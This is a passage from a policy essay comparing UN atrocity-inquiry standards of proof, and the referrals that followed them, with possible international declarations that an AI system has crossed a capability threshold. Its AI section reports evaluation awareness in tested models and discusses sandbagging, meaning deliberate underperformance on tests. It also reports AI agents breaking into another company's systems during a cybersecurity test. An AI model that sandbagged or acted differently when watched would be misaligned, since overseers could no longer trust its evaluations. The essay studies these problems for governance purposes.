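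If he is right about the flexibility, the words "fully conclusive" no longer tell a reader quite as much as they did in 2015.

Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" (AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026)). The ruling is binding, unlike the mission's recommendations. The Court ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects and prosecute them if warranted, change its laws, let displaced Rohingya return safely, and report within two years on restitution and compensation.

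### What this could mean for Gaza

South Africa's genocide case against Israel is still before the Court, and the judges may have to weigh the work of the UN commission that found genocide in Gaza. The commission called some of its evidence "fully conclusive". That description should not affect the Court's assessment, because the Court applies the standard itself and would still examine the source, method and quality of the evidence.

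The Court might assess the 2025 finding less favourably than the Myanmar mission's findings. One of the commissioners behind the 2025 finding had questioned Israel's membership of the UN, which bears directly on whether the source was neutral. The evidential value of ministers' recorded speeches, however, does not depend on the commissioners' impartiality, and the judges can interpret the speeches themselves.

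The facts of the two cases also differ. Milanovic notes that most of the people Myanmar's soldiers killed were already in the soldiers' power, whereas most deaths in Gaza came from the fighting. The Court confirmed in the Myanmar case that a killing can be a genocidal act even if it was lawful under the law of armed conflict, but that whether an army complied with that law can be relevant to its intent. Israel will be better able than Myanmar was to argue that it was aiming at fighters, and South Africa will need evidence, from individual attacks or the whole campaign, that this does not explain what Israel's forces did.

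## What governments and prosecutors did with the findings

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hold a state responsible for genocide, but it cannot try or imprison anyone, and The Gambia's case took seven years. Commissions usually recommend other action, such as a referral to the International Criminal Court (ICC), sanctions or trials in national courts. The response has varied greatly. Two months after the Darfur commission reported, the Security Council referred the situation to the ICC, as the commission had recommended. The Council has never made the referral recommended by the North Korea commission, which had a year to investigate, compared with three months for Darfur.

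### Darfur: a referral and its price

On 31 March 2005 the Security Council referred Darfur to the ICC in Resolution 1593, which opens by taking note of the commission's report. Sudan had not joined the Court, so a referral was the only way to give the Court jurisdiction there, as Human Rights Watch noted at the time.

At the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005), several members relied on that report. Romania's ambassador spoke of "the debt we owe to the Cassese Commission". Argentina's ambassador based his vote on the report, which he said contained irrefutable evidence of crimes against humanity. The commissioners had written only that the attacks might amount to such crimes.

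The United States also had no doubts about the atrocities, which it had already called genocide. But it did not accept that the Court could try citizens of states that had not joined it, and it preferred a new tribunal in Africa. Dworkin (2005), in *United Nations Security Council Votes to Refer Darfur Crimes*, described a stand-off that lasted for weeks and ended when the United States won an exemption from the Court's jurisdiction for people from non-member states, other than Sudan, who served in UN or African Union operations in Sudan. Under the resolution, the UN would also pay none of the costs.

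The United States then abstained. China also abstained, because it wanted Sudanese courts to try the suspects and objected to a referral without Sudan's consent. Algeria abstained because it preferred an African Union plan, and Brazil because it favoured a referral but not the exemption. The commission's report was probably necessary for the referral, since it gave the members an agreed account of the crimes and a specific recommendation. Without the exemption, however, the United States might well have vetoed the referral despite the report.

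### Twenty years to a conviction

In April 2005 the Secretary-General gave the ICC's prosecutor the Darfur commission's sealed list of 51 names. The list did not bind the prosecutor, who opened his own investigation that June. The first two warrants, in 2007, were for Ahmed Haroun, a former junior interior minister, and Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Janjaweed leader known as Ali Kushayb.

Kushayb surrendered in the Central African Republic in 2020. His trial began in April 2022, and on 6 October 2025 the judges convicted him on 27 of 31 counts, including ordering his men to murder and rape. They sentenced him to 20 years in prison that December. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, lists his conviction as the first in any situation the Security Council has referred to the Court.

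Both sides in the case have appealed against the sentence, and the defence has also appealed against the conviction. Rulings are expected in the first half of 2027, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The International Criminal Court's *Decision on the "Defence Application under Regulation 37(2)* (2026) lists some of the issues the defence plans to raise, including that Sudan is not a member of the Court and whether the defendant has been correctly identified. The trial judges must still decide on reparations. At a hearing in September 2026, the victims' lawyer said that seven victims taking part in the case had already died (allAfrica's *Sudan*, 2026).

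Another Darfur case collapsed in July 2026. Abdallah Banda, a rebel commander, faced three war crimes charges over a deadly attack on African Union peacekeepers in 2007. Judges had found substantial grounds to believe he was guilty, but prosecutors later said they could no longer prove the case at trial. Corder (2026), in *ICC drops war crimes case against fugitive Sudan rebel Abdallah Banda*, reported that the judges were not convinced the evidence had deteriorated that far. They ended the proceedings because they could not hold a fair trial with a prosecutor who refused to present the case.

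Three men are still wanted: Haroun, former president Omar al-Bashir and former defence minister Abdel Raheem Hussein. Sudan's military detained Haroun again on 8 November 2026, according to the Associated Press (*Sudan's military again detains International Criminal Court fugitive Haroun, lawyers say*, 2026). Ten days later, Human Rights Watch called on the authorities to send him to The Hague immediately (*Sudan*, 2026). Resolution 1593 obliges them to do so, but the Court has no police to make them comply.

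Sudan's government does cooperate with the ICC when the suspects are its enemies. Since 2023 it has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, and it has let ICC investigators into the country to find witnesses to massacres in Darfur. Radio Dabanga's *ICC Deputy Prosecutor* reports that in July 2026 a Sudanese diplomat complained to the Security Council that the Court had issued no warrants for these crimes. At the same meeting, the deputy prosecutor asked Sudan to hand over its own three fugitives. The RSF has not answered the prosecutors' requests.

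The ICC can investigate the new massacres in Darfur, including killings in El Fasher, because the 2005 referral has no end date. But the referral covers only Darfur, and the war has spread far beyond it. The UN's current fact-finding mission on Sudan has found that both sides committed war crimes, and it wants the Court's jurisdiction extended to the rest of the country. Until that happens, the Court cannot investigate similar killings in Khartoum, however good the evidence is.

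### Syria: thirteen votes and two vetoes

By May 2014 the Syria commission had been reporting for two and a half years. Navi Pillay, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, had said that its evidence indicated responsibility "at the highest level of government", including President Assad. Syria was not a member of the ICC, so France drafted a Security Council referral, which 65 states co-sponsored. On 22 May, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for it, two more than had supported the Darfur referral, but Russia and China vetoed it (UNifeed's *UN / SYRIA ICC VOTE* (2014)).

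Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, questioned whether France wanted a pretext for armed intervention, according to Dawn's *Russia, China veto UN bid to refer Syria to ICC*. He may have been thinking of Libya, which the Council had unanimously referred to the ICC in February 2011, within weeks of authorising the use of force there. That precedent gives Russia's concern some substance, but a referral does not itself authorise force, and Russia could have vetoed a later resolution that did.

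China had objected in 2005 to the Court's acting against the will of a non-member, yet it let the Darfur referral pass. Russia had voted for that referral, as the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Statement on Today's Veto of a UN Security Council Resolution* pointed out. Weaker evidence in Syria cannot explain either country's position, because the commission there had worked for much longer than the one in Darfur. Russia's alliance with Assad, whose forces it armed, better explains its vote.

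### North Korea: on the agenda, without a referral

In its resolution of 18 December 2014, the General Assembly encouraged the Security Council to consider referring North Korea to the ICC and imposing sanctions on those most responsible for the crimes the commission had found. The vote was 116 to 20, with 53 abstentions.

Four days later the Council voted by 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to put the situation in North Korea on its agenda. China and Russia voted against but could not block the decision, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions such as what the Council will discuss. Until then the Council had dealt with North Korea mainly over its nuclear weapons.

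The Council held meetings on human rights in North Korea in each of the next three years. In 2018, while the United States was negotiating with Kim Jong Un, supporters could not get the nine votes needed to hold another. Public meetings resumed in 2023. Nobody has put a referral to a vote, presumably because China would veto it.

The commission's report led to some of this. The ten members who requested the agenda item cited it, and OHCHR opened an office in Seoul in 2015 to continue collecting evidence, as the commission had recommended. The office preserves testimony for a future trial, but neither step gives a court jurisdiction to hold one.

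### Building case files

On 21 December 2016, the General Assembly partially got around the Syria veto by creating an investigative mechanism, known as the IIIM, to prepare evidence for any court that might later be able to use it. The vote was 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The Assembly's supporters could answer that the IIIM had no power to prosecute or compel cooperation.

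The Human Rights Council set up a similar mechanism for Myanmar, the IIMM, on 27 September 2018 by 35 votes to 3, with 7 abstentions. The fact-finding mission had recommended such a body a month earlier.

| | Commission of inquiry | Investigative mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Establish what happened and report on it | Collect evidence and build files on suspects |
| Main users | UN bodies, governments and the public | Prosecutors and courts |
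| Standard | Usually reasonable grounds to believe | No verdict of its own; prepares evidence for criminal trials |
| Evidence | Often confidential interviews, summarised in a report | Full statements, custody records, and evidence that helps the suspect as well as evidence against him |

In the invented shooting at the brickworks, the commission could stop once it had reasonable grounds to believe that soldiers of the Fourth Brigade had shot at least 14 prisoners. A mechanism would concentrate on the captain named on the commission's sealed list. It would look for his posting order, his radio traffic and soldiers who had heard him give the command. It would also have to keep a hospital record suggesting he was elsewhere that night, because his lawyer would be entitled to use it. Prosecutors call material that connects a particular suspect to a crime "linkage evidence", and survivors can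 rarely supply it.

Both mechanisms restrict who may receive their files. Like a commission, the IIMM needs the consent of whoever provided the information to share it. It may share material for non-criminal proceedings, which is how its evidence reached the ICJ. The Syria mechanism will not support a case in which the suspect could face the death penalty.

By 2024, authorities in more than a dozen countries had sent the Syria mechanism several hundred requests for assistance. These requests show that prosecutors find the mechanism useful, but their number is a poor measure of results, because one investigation can produce many requests and may never lead to a trial.

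### Trials far from the crime

Several European countries have universal jurisdiction laws, which let their courts try certain grave crimes even if foreigners committed them abroad against other foreigners. These courts can act without the Security Council's approval, but they usually need a suspect whom the authorities can arrest. Some former Syrian officials had come to Europe among the refugees.

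The best-known trial took place in Koblenz, Germany, where a court sentenced Anwar Raslan to life in prison in January 2022 for crimes against humanity, including 27 murders. Raslan had been in charge of interrogations at a Damascus prison run by one of Assad's intelligence services. The court had already convicted a lower-ranking officer, Eyad al-Gharib, who had helped take protesters to the prison.

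The Syria mechanism assisted Germany's federal prosecutors, but they had begun collecting evidence on Syria in 2011, five years before the mechanism existed. At trial they could call survivors living in Europe and use photographs of dead detainees that a military photographer had smuggled out of Syria. Raslan had also told German police about his former work. UN evidence probably strengthened the case, but Germany might well have convicted him without it.

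A finding that an army broke the law does not prove that a particular officer is guilty. In June 2024 a Stockholm court acquitted Mohammed Hamo, a former Syrian brigadier general accused of aiding indiscriminate attacks in 2012. The judges accepted that the Syrian army had waged war unlawfully, but did not find enough evidence that Hamo's own work had contributed to the attacks named in the charges.

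### Sanctions, arms embargoes and asylum

Governments can also act on a finding without going to court. In February 2016 the United States passed a law requiring the Secretary of State to give due consideration to the commission's findings on North Korea when reporting on those responsible for abuses there. That July the US Treasury sanctioned Kim Jong Un by name for the first time. The connection is unusually well documented because the law mentions the commission. But Congress passed the law weeks after a North Korean nuclear test, and might not have acted on the human rights findings alone.

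Two days before the Darfur referral, the Security Council extended its arms embargo to every party to the conflict, including Sudan's government. The original embargo, imposed in July 2004, covered only militias and other non-government forces in Darfur. The commission had since reported that the government and the Janjaweed were both responsible for serious crimes, which made it hard to defend an embargo on only one of them. The report was therefore a good reason for the extension, but the Council had already chosen to use an arms embargo before the commission existed.

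Asylum tribunals also use the findings. In 2016 a British immigration tribunal considered the UN inquiry on Eritrea, among much other evidence, when it set guidance for deciding Eritreans' claims. It concluded that people of military age who had left illegally would generally be at risk of persecution or ill-treatment if Britain sent them back. Findings on reasonable grounds suit asylum cases well because British law at the time required only a reasonable degree of likelihood that the person would be persecuted. The standard was low because returning someone to torture is a much worse mistake than sheltering someone who would have been safe.

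A company has also acted on a commission's findings. Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, on the day in August 2018 when the Myanmar mission published its report, and cited the report as a reason. The US Treasury had imposed sanctions on the army's 33rd and 99th Light Infantry Divisions ten days earlier, so the published report cannot have caused those sanctions.

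### What would have happened anyway

The order of events helps to separate the effects of a commission's findings from what governments were already doing. In the clearest case, the Human Rights Council created its Libya commission on 25 February 2011, and the Security Council referred the situation in Libya to the ICC the next day, before the commission had interviewed anyone.

| Situation | Work by a UN inquiry beforehand | Result in the Security Council | Another forum |
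|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur, 2005 | Three months | Referral, 11 to 0 with 4 abstentions | Not needed for jurisdiction |
| Libya, 2011 | None | Unanimous referral | Not needed for jurisdiction |
| Syria, 2014 | More than two years | 13 to 2, vetoed | National courts |
| North Korea, 2014 | About a year | On the agenda; no vote on a referral | Very little |
| Myanmar, 2018 | More than a year | No vote on a referral | ICC through Bangladesh; ICJ |

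Security Council members seldom support a referral to the International Criminal Court without some credible account of atrocities, but once they have one, further proof has done little to change a permanent member's vote. The Council referred Libya but not Syria, although the evidence on Syria was stronger.

Myanmar also had powerful allies on the Security Council, but its victims had fled to Bangladesh, which had joined the ICC. In September 2018 the Court's judges held that deporting people across the border was a crime committed partly in Bangladesh, which gave the Court jurisdiction. The prosecutor had asked for that ruling in April, before the mission reported. In November 2024 her successor applied for a warrant against Min Aung Hlaing for deportation and persecution as crimes against humanity. The application did not include genocide, the mission's most serious accusation.

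The ICJ case depended more on the mission. The Gambia's justice minister, Abubacarr Tambadou, had worked as a lawyer at the Rwanda tribunal and visited the refugee camps in May 2018, so he had his own reasons to act. But a country as small as The Gambia could not have carried out hundreds of interviews itself, and the Court relied on the mission's reports in its first order. The Court had jurisdiction because both The Gambia and Myanmar had joined the Genocide Convention. The North Korea commission found crimes against humanity, which no equivalent treaty in force covers.

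The ICC did not need a referral for Gaza either, because Palestine had joined the Court. Its prosecutor opened an investigation in March 2021, two months before the Human Rights Council created its commission on Israel. The Court issued warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant for war crimes and crimes against humanity in November 2024, ten months before the commission found genocide. The genocide finding therefore did not cause the warrants, though the commission's earlier reports may have helped investigators.

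The Darfur compromise would be much harder to repeat now. Security Council Report counts nine ICC members on the Security Council in 2026, the number of votes a referral needs. But Russia has turned against the Court since it issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin in 2023, and the United States has sanctioned its judges. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio launched a campaign to "dismantle" the Court, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). If a commission recommended a referral today, the referral would need the consent of at least two governments that are trying to weaken the Court.

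Most victims, then, need some other court that has jurisdiction and can reach a suspect. Whether one exists depends on which treaties a state has joined, where its victims fled and where its former officials now live. Even a judgment from such a court may bring a case back to the Security Council. Velez (2026) reports in *Myanmar* that the International Commission of Jurists, a group of judges and lawyers, wants governments to consider Article 94(2) of the UN Charter if Myanmar ignores the genocide ruling. Under that article The Gambia could ask the Council to enforce the judgment, but any permanent member could veto the measures.

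## Could a finding at this level support an AI capability declaration?

Governments have used findings on reasonable grounds to help justify arms embargoes, sanctions and asylum decisions. Some plans for controlling artificial intelligence would need a similar finding about what an AI system can do. For example, states might agree to stop training more powerful AI systems once any system could break into well-protected computers without human help. (Training is the computation that creates or improves an AI model.) Somebody would then have to establish that a system had crossed that threshold, and its developer might dispute the finding.

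A capability declaration is a formal finding, with consequences attached, by an international body that an AI system has crossed an agreed capability threshold. No international body has the power to make one today. If states created a body with that power, meeting the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard would be enough to justify a short pause while inspectors tested the system, but not a halt lasting years.

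### Who would decide, and on what proof

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Without waiting for a capability declaration, the treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and require approval for runs above a hundredth of that limit. They would rather limit what systems can do, but they chose to limit computation because inspectors can count chips and estimate operations, while nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a limit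 on computation.

Computation is an imperfect measure of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a run at the limit could produce a system that would have taken nine times as many operations at the start. The treaty would restrict the research behind this trend, but some progress might continue, so the treaty's technical body could test approved models and propose new limits.

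The technical body could also pause a training run if monitoring indicated "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This is the closest the treaty comes to a capability declaration. The draft does not define "worrisome" or state how sure the technical body must be. Its other important decisions have similar gaps:

| Decision | Who makes it | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | The technical body | Monitoring "indicates" something worrisome |
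| Tighten the limits in an emergency, for 30 days | The head of the technical body | Inaction "poses a security risk" |
| Inspect a suspected site | The United States and China, by consensus | "Credible information" |
| Find that a state broke the treaty | The United States and China, by consensus | None stated |
| Sabotage or bomb a facility, as a last resort | Any member state, with a review by the United States and China | "Credible evidence" |

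The draft treaty does not define "credible information" or "credible evidence". Ali and colleagues noted that "credible evidence" signals a low threshold in UN reports, yet under this treaty it could justify an air strike. The treaty also makes proof easier by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A state would need evidence of a large, forbidden computation, but not evidence that the resulting system was dangerous.

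The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. Either government could therefore free its own company's training run from a pause, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block a referral. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve a monitored run before it started, so each government could prevent the other's runs from starting but could not keep them paused later.

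The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but it could not make a capability declaration under its current mandate. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must synthesise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add shorter thematic briefs.

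The UN General Assembly gave the panel no power to test a model or enter a laboratory, and set no standard of proof for its conclusions. It also excluded military AI from the panel's work, although the ability to break into computers matters to armies as well as criminals. The panel could still report that published research shows a dangerous ability, but no government would have to act on that finding.

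### What developers do now

For now, AI companies decide for themselves when their systems have crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American developers of Claude and ChatGPT, have policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and both have applied stronger safeguards without proof that a system needed them.

In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 protections meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, although it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to need them. Its policy required these protections unless Anthropic had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that its new agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the agent as having that ability anyway,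 and called this "a precautionary approach".

These rules put the burden of proof on the developer. If a developer cannot decide whether its model is dangerous, it has to act as though the model is, whereas a UN commission that cannot decide whether an army committed a crime makes no finding against the army.

In 2026 OpenAI moved from precaution to positive findings. Its policy rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet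 meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI kept testing and wrote 25 days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI named no standard of proof and gave no probability in either announcement, but readers could tell that the second expressed more certainty. Two days after the second announcement, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026).

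By November OpenAI was using firmer words. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two newer models. OpenAI "determined" that both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released externally to do so. For its earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI had written only that it was "treating" them as High in cybersecurity and biology.

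Anthropic has found it harder to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. Two weeks later it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around regular reports that quantify the risk from all its released models. The first version of the policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next threshold, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

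AiNews reported that Anthropic had hoped thresholds would give the whole industry clear points at which to act together, but had encountered a "zone of ambiguity". This counts against capability declarations, because if a developer with full access to its own model can't confidently tell whether it has crossed a threshold, inspectors with a few weeks' access may struggle too.

OpenAI's experience is more encouraging, but the consequences of its findings were milder than an international halt would be. The company chose its own safeguards and released Astra almost immediately after deciding that the system had crossed the capability threshold.

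### How the evidence differs

One of the main arguments for a low standard in UN inquiries is that investigators may never be able to get better evidence. A commission investigates past events, which it cannot repeat to check a witness's account, and its evidence deteriorates as people forget or die. This argument is weaker for AI capability declarations, because inspectors with access to a system could get better evidence in days by giving it the same task a hundred times or having a second team design a different task.

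A finding that an AI system can do something dangerous also does not depend on anyone's intent, which is the hardest question in a genocide inquiry.

A successful test can be very strong evidence that an AI system has a capability. A working attack proves that the system could carry it out, whereas a refugee's account can't prove who ordered a massacre. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The company worried that material from the test had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

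The threshold, however, refers to *many* critical systems. The two expert demonstrations that OpenAI described involved a browser and an operating system, not a power grid or a bank. OpenAI may well be right, but its conclusion rests partly on inferring a general ability from a few successes. The Goldstone mission similarly inferred a policy from incidents. More tests could strengthen OpenAI's inference, but states would still have to decide how many systems count as "many" when they wrote the treaty.

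A failed test is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have used poor instructions or withheld a tool that an attacker would have. Scher and colleagues point out that somebody could discover a new way to prompt an old system that makes it perform much better. Unlike a finding that a village did not burn, a finding that a system cannot do something may therefore become false without any change to the system.

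Safeguards also complicate testing. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, testers learn about its safeguards but not whether it could have helped. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the outside testing group SecureBio therefore examined several versions of the model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. An international body with access only to the public version might seriously underestimate what a system can do.

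Some models also show signs of evaluation awareness, which means recognising that they are being tested. Forkast reports that the testing group Apollo Research found these signs in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more of them in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Mowshowitz also worries about "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. Evaluation awareness makes reassuring results less reliable, especially results about how a model will behave, although it does not by itself show that a model is hiding an ability. After publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

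Evaluation awareness therefore casts more doubt on a failed test than on a successful one. A model that recognises a test might deliberately fail to attack a browser, but it cannot fake a successful attack when the testers can watch it work.

Access could be a bigger obstacle than it was for inquiries into atrocities. Investigators barred from North Korea could still interview people who had left and buy satellite images. With an unreleased model, there would be no refugees to interview, and satellite images of a data centre would not show what the model inside can do. Employees could report what they know, and the treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect them and offer them asylum, but most could describe only the tests they had seen.

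A company may refuse access because it wants to protect trade secrets, so its refusal is poor evidence that a model is dangerous. If a treaty makes access a condition of training, inspectors can stop the run because the company broke that condition, without inferring anything from the refusal. The commissions could not respond to a refusal in this way.

### Two illustrative calculations

The formula for choosing a standard of proof in UN inquiries also works for AI. A false alarm stops work on a system that is below the capability threshold, and a miss lets a dangerous one continue. If, for example, a false alarm causes 1 unit of harm and a miss causes 9, the body should act once the probability that a system is over the threshold passes 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. "Reasonable grounds" would be more than enough to justify acting on any ordinary reading of the phrase.

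The second illustration concerns how often such declarations would be right. Suppose that 50 systems exist and 5 of them are over the line. Tests detect 90% of the dangerous systems but also raise a false alarm for 10% of the others. On average, the results would be:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the line | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Under the line | 4.5 | 40.5 | 45 |
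| Total | 9 | 41 | 50 |

If the body made a declaration after every positive result from a "90% accurate" test, half of its declarations would be wrong. Nine times as many systems are under the line as over it, so a small error rate among them produces as many positive results as a high detection rate among the dangerous ones.

The two results are compatible. A system that tests positive has a 50% chance of being over the threshold, which is five times the 10% needed to justify acting. A body could be wrong half the time and still be right to act each time, provided that false alarms do little harm.

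The figures in the table would change if dangerous models sandbagged, or hid their abilities during tests. If tests then detected only half of these models, the chance that a system with a negative result was dangerous would rise from about 1% to about 6%. That is still below 10%, but the body would miss half of the dangerous systems it was created to find.

All these numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. The required probability is 50% if a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, but close to zero if a miss could kill everyone. A body would then have to act against almost any powerful system, and would have little reason to wait for a capability finding. Scher and colleagues take roughly this position, arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that large training runs should be banned in advance.

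### The dispute over a low standard

Supporters of a low standard can argue that delay is especially dangerous here. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well. A thief could also copy a finished model. If governments waited until a system had done serious harm, they would have excellent proof of its abilities, but it would be too late to prevent that harm.

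The developer also holds most of the evidence. If the body needed very strong proof to act, a company could protect itself by testing less or keeping its results secret, as a government can by closing its borders to investigators. Companies already restrict their own models when they cannot rule out a dangerous ability. It would be strange for states to demand much more proof than that before taking a comparable step.

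The word "comparable" matters, though. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its own model under rules it could change. A declaration under the imagined treaty would stop training everywhere, including at companies whose systems nobody had tested. A false alarm would do far more harm than a pause at a single laboratory, so the declaration would require a higher probability.

Rivalry makes a low standard easier to abuse. A government whose companies are behind would gain from a declaration that stopped the leading companies. Its experts might, without lying, be a little quicker to find reasonable grounds in a doubtful result from a rival's laboratory than in one from their own. Repeated false alarms would also do lasting damage, because governments that had stopped training for nothing four or five times might ignore the next declaration.

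Critics can also argue that harsh consequences would discourage honesty. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that Astra had reached the Critical level, which meant some delay and extra safeguards. If the same disclosure could stop the company's training for years, its lawyers would probably advise against publishing it, and its managers might prefer not to run the test.

The case for a low standard is therefore strong when a halt is brief and applies to one system, but it weakens as the halt gets longer and covers more developers. A treaty could set a higher standard for longer, broader halts.

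### A short pause, then stronger proof

In a two-stage design, the body would first need reasonable grounds to believe that a system had crossed the threshold. It could then order a pause of, say, 30 days in further training of that system and require the developer to admit inspectors. It would need stronger proof, such as clear and convincing evidence, to impose a lasting halt on all developers. Courts already work in a similar way. The International Court of Justice, for example, needed far less proof for its interim order to Myanmar than for its 2026 judgment.

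The cost formula supports requiring a higher probability for a long halt than for a short pause. If a one-month pause costs 1 unit and costs grow in proportion to time, a three-year halt costs 36. With the cost of a miss still at 9, the required probability rises from 10% for the pause to 36 ÷ (36 + 9), or 80%, for the halt. The 50% chance after one positive test justifies the pause but not the halt.

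Suppose inspectors then give the nine paused systems a second, independent test of the same quality. About 4.5 would test positive again, and 90% of those would really be over the line, which is enough to justify the halt. The share of mistaken declarations would fall from half to a tenth.

The other 4.5 systems would pass the second test, but each would still have a 10% chance of being over the threshold, exactly the level at which a pause becomes worthwhile. One clean retest should therefore not end the inspection automatically. Inspectors would do better to use a more sensitive test or let the work resume under close monitoring.

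This calculation depends on the tests being independent. If both used the same poor instructions, or if the model recognised both and deliberately underperformed, the second result would add almost nothing, like a refugee's account that only repeats a neighbour's story. The second team should write new tasks, use different tools and, if possible, test a version of the model without safeguards.

Events in 2026 suggest that 30 days could be long enough. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding about Astra. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings after four days and finished its report after 18, on 13 November. A pause of this length is also feasible. After AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks.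 It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August.

These timetables come from a developer that wanted the testing done. A company that opposed the inspection could spend 30 days arguing about confidentiality, so the time limit should run only while inspectors have the access they need.

The treaty must also specify what happens if the pause expires without a decision. If work can then resume, the developer gains from every delay, and a single veto can release the system. If the pause continues until everyone agrees to lift it, one hostile government can turn a month's pause into a permanent halt based only on reasonable grounds. A better rule would allow one fixed-length extension if independent experts judged that the system was more likely than not over the capability threshold. After that, the body would have to meet the higher standard or let the work resume.

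The wording of a declaration matters as much as its standard. An invented example shows how inspectors could separate what they saw from what they inferred:

> We have reasonable grounds to believe that System A is over the agreed threshold. In our tests it broke into one browser and one operating system without human help. We infer, but have not shown, that it could do the same to the computers that run a power grid. Its developer must stop training it for 30 days and give us a version without safeguards.

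If the later tests succeeded, the inspectors could publish a second declaration at a higher grade, just as El Salvador's Truth Commission gave higher grades to findings with stronger evidence. If the tests failed, someone would need the authority to withdraw the first declaration. Nobody had that authority when Goldstone changed his mind about Gaza.

The design would not satisfy people who think a miss could mean extinction. If a miss causes 900 units of harm instead of 9, even the three-year halt is justified at a probability of about 4%, and asking for clear and convincing evidence would be reckless. People who expect a miss to cause serious but recoverable harm, such as a wave of cyberattacks, have good reason to insist on the higher standard. Inspectors cannot settle that disagreement by testing a system, so governments would have to resolve it before writing either standard into a treaty.
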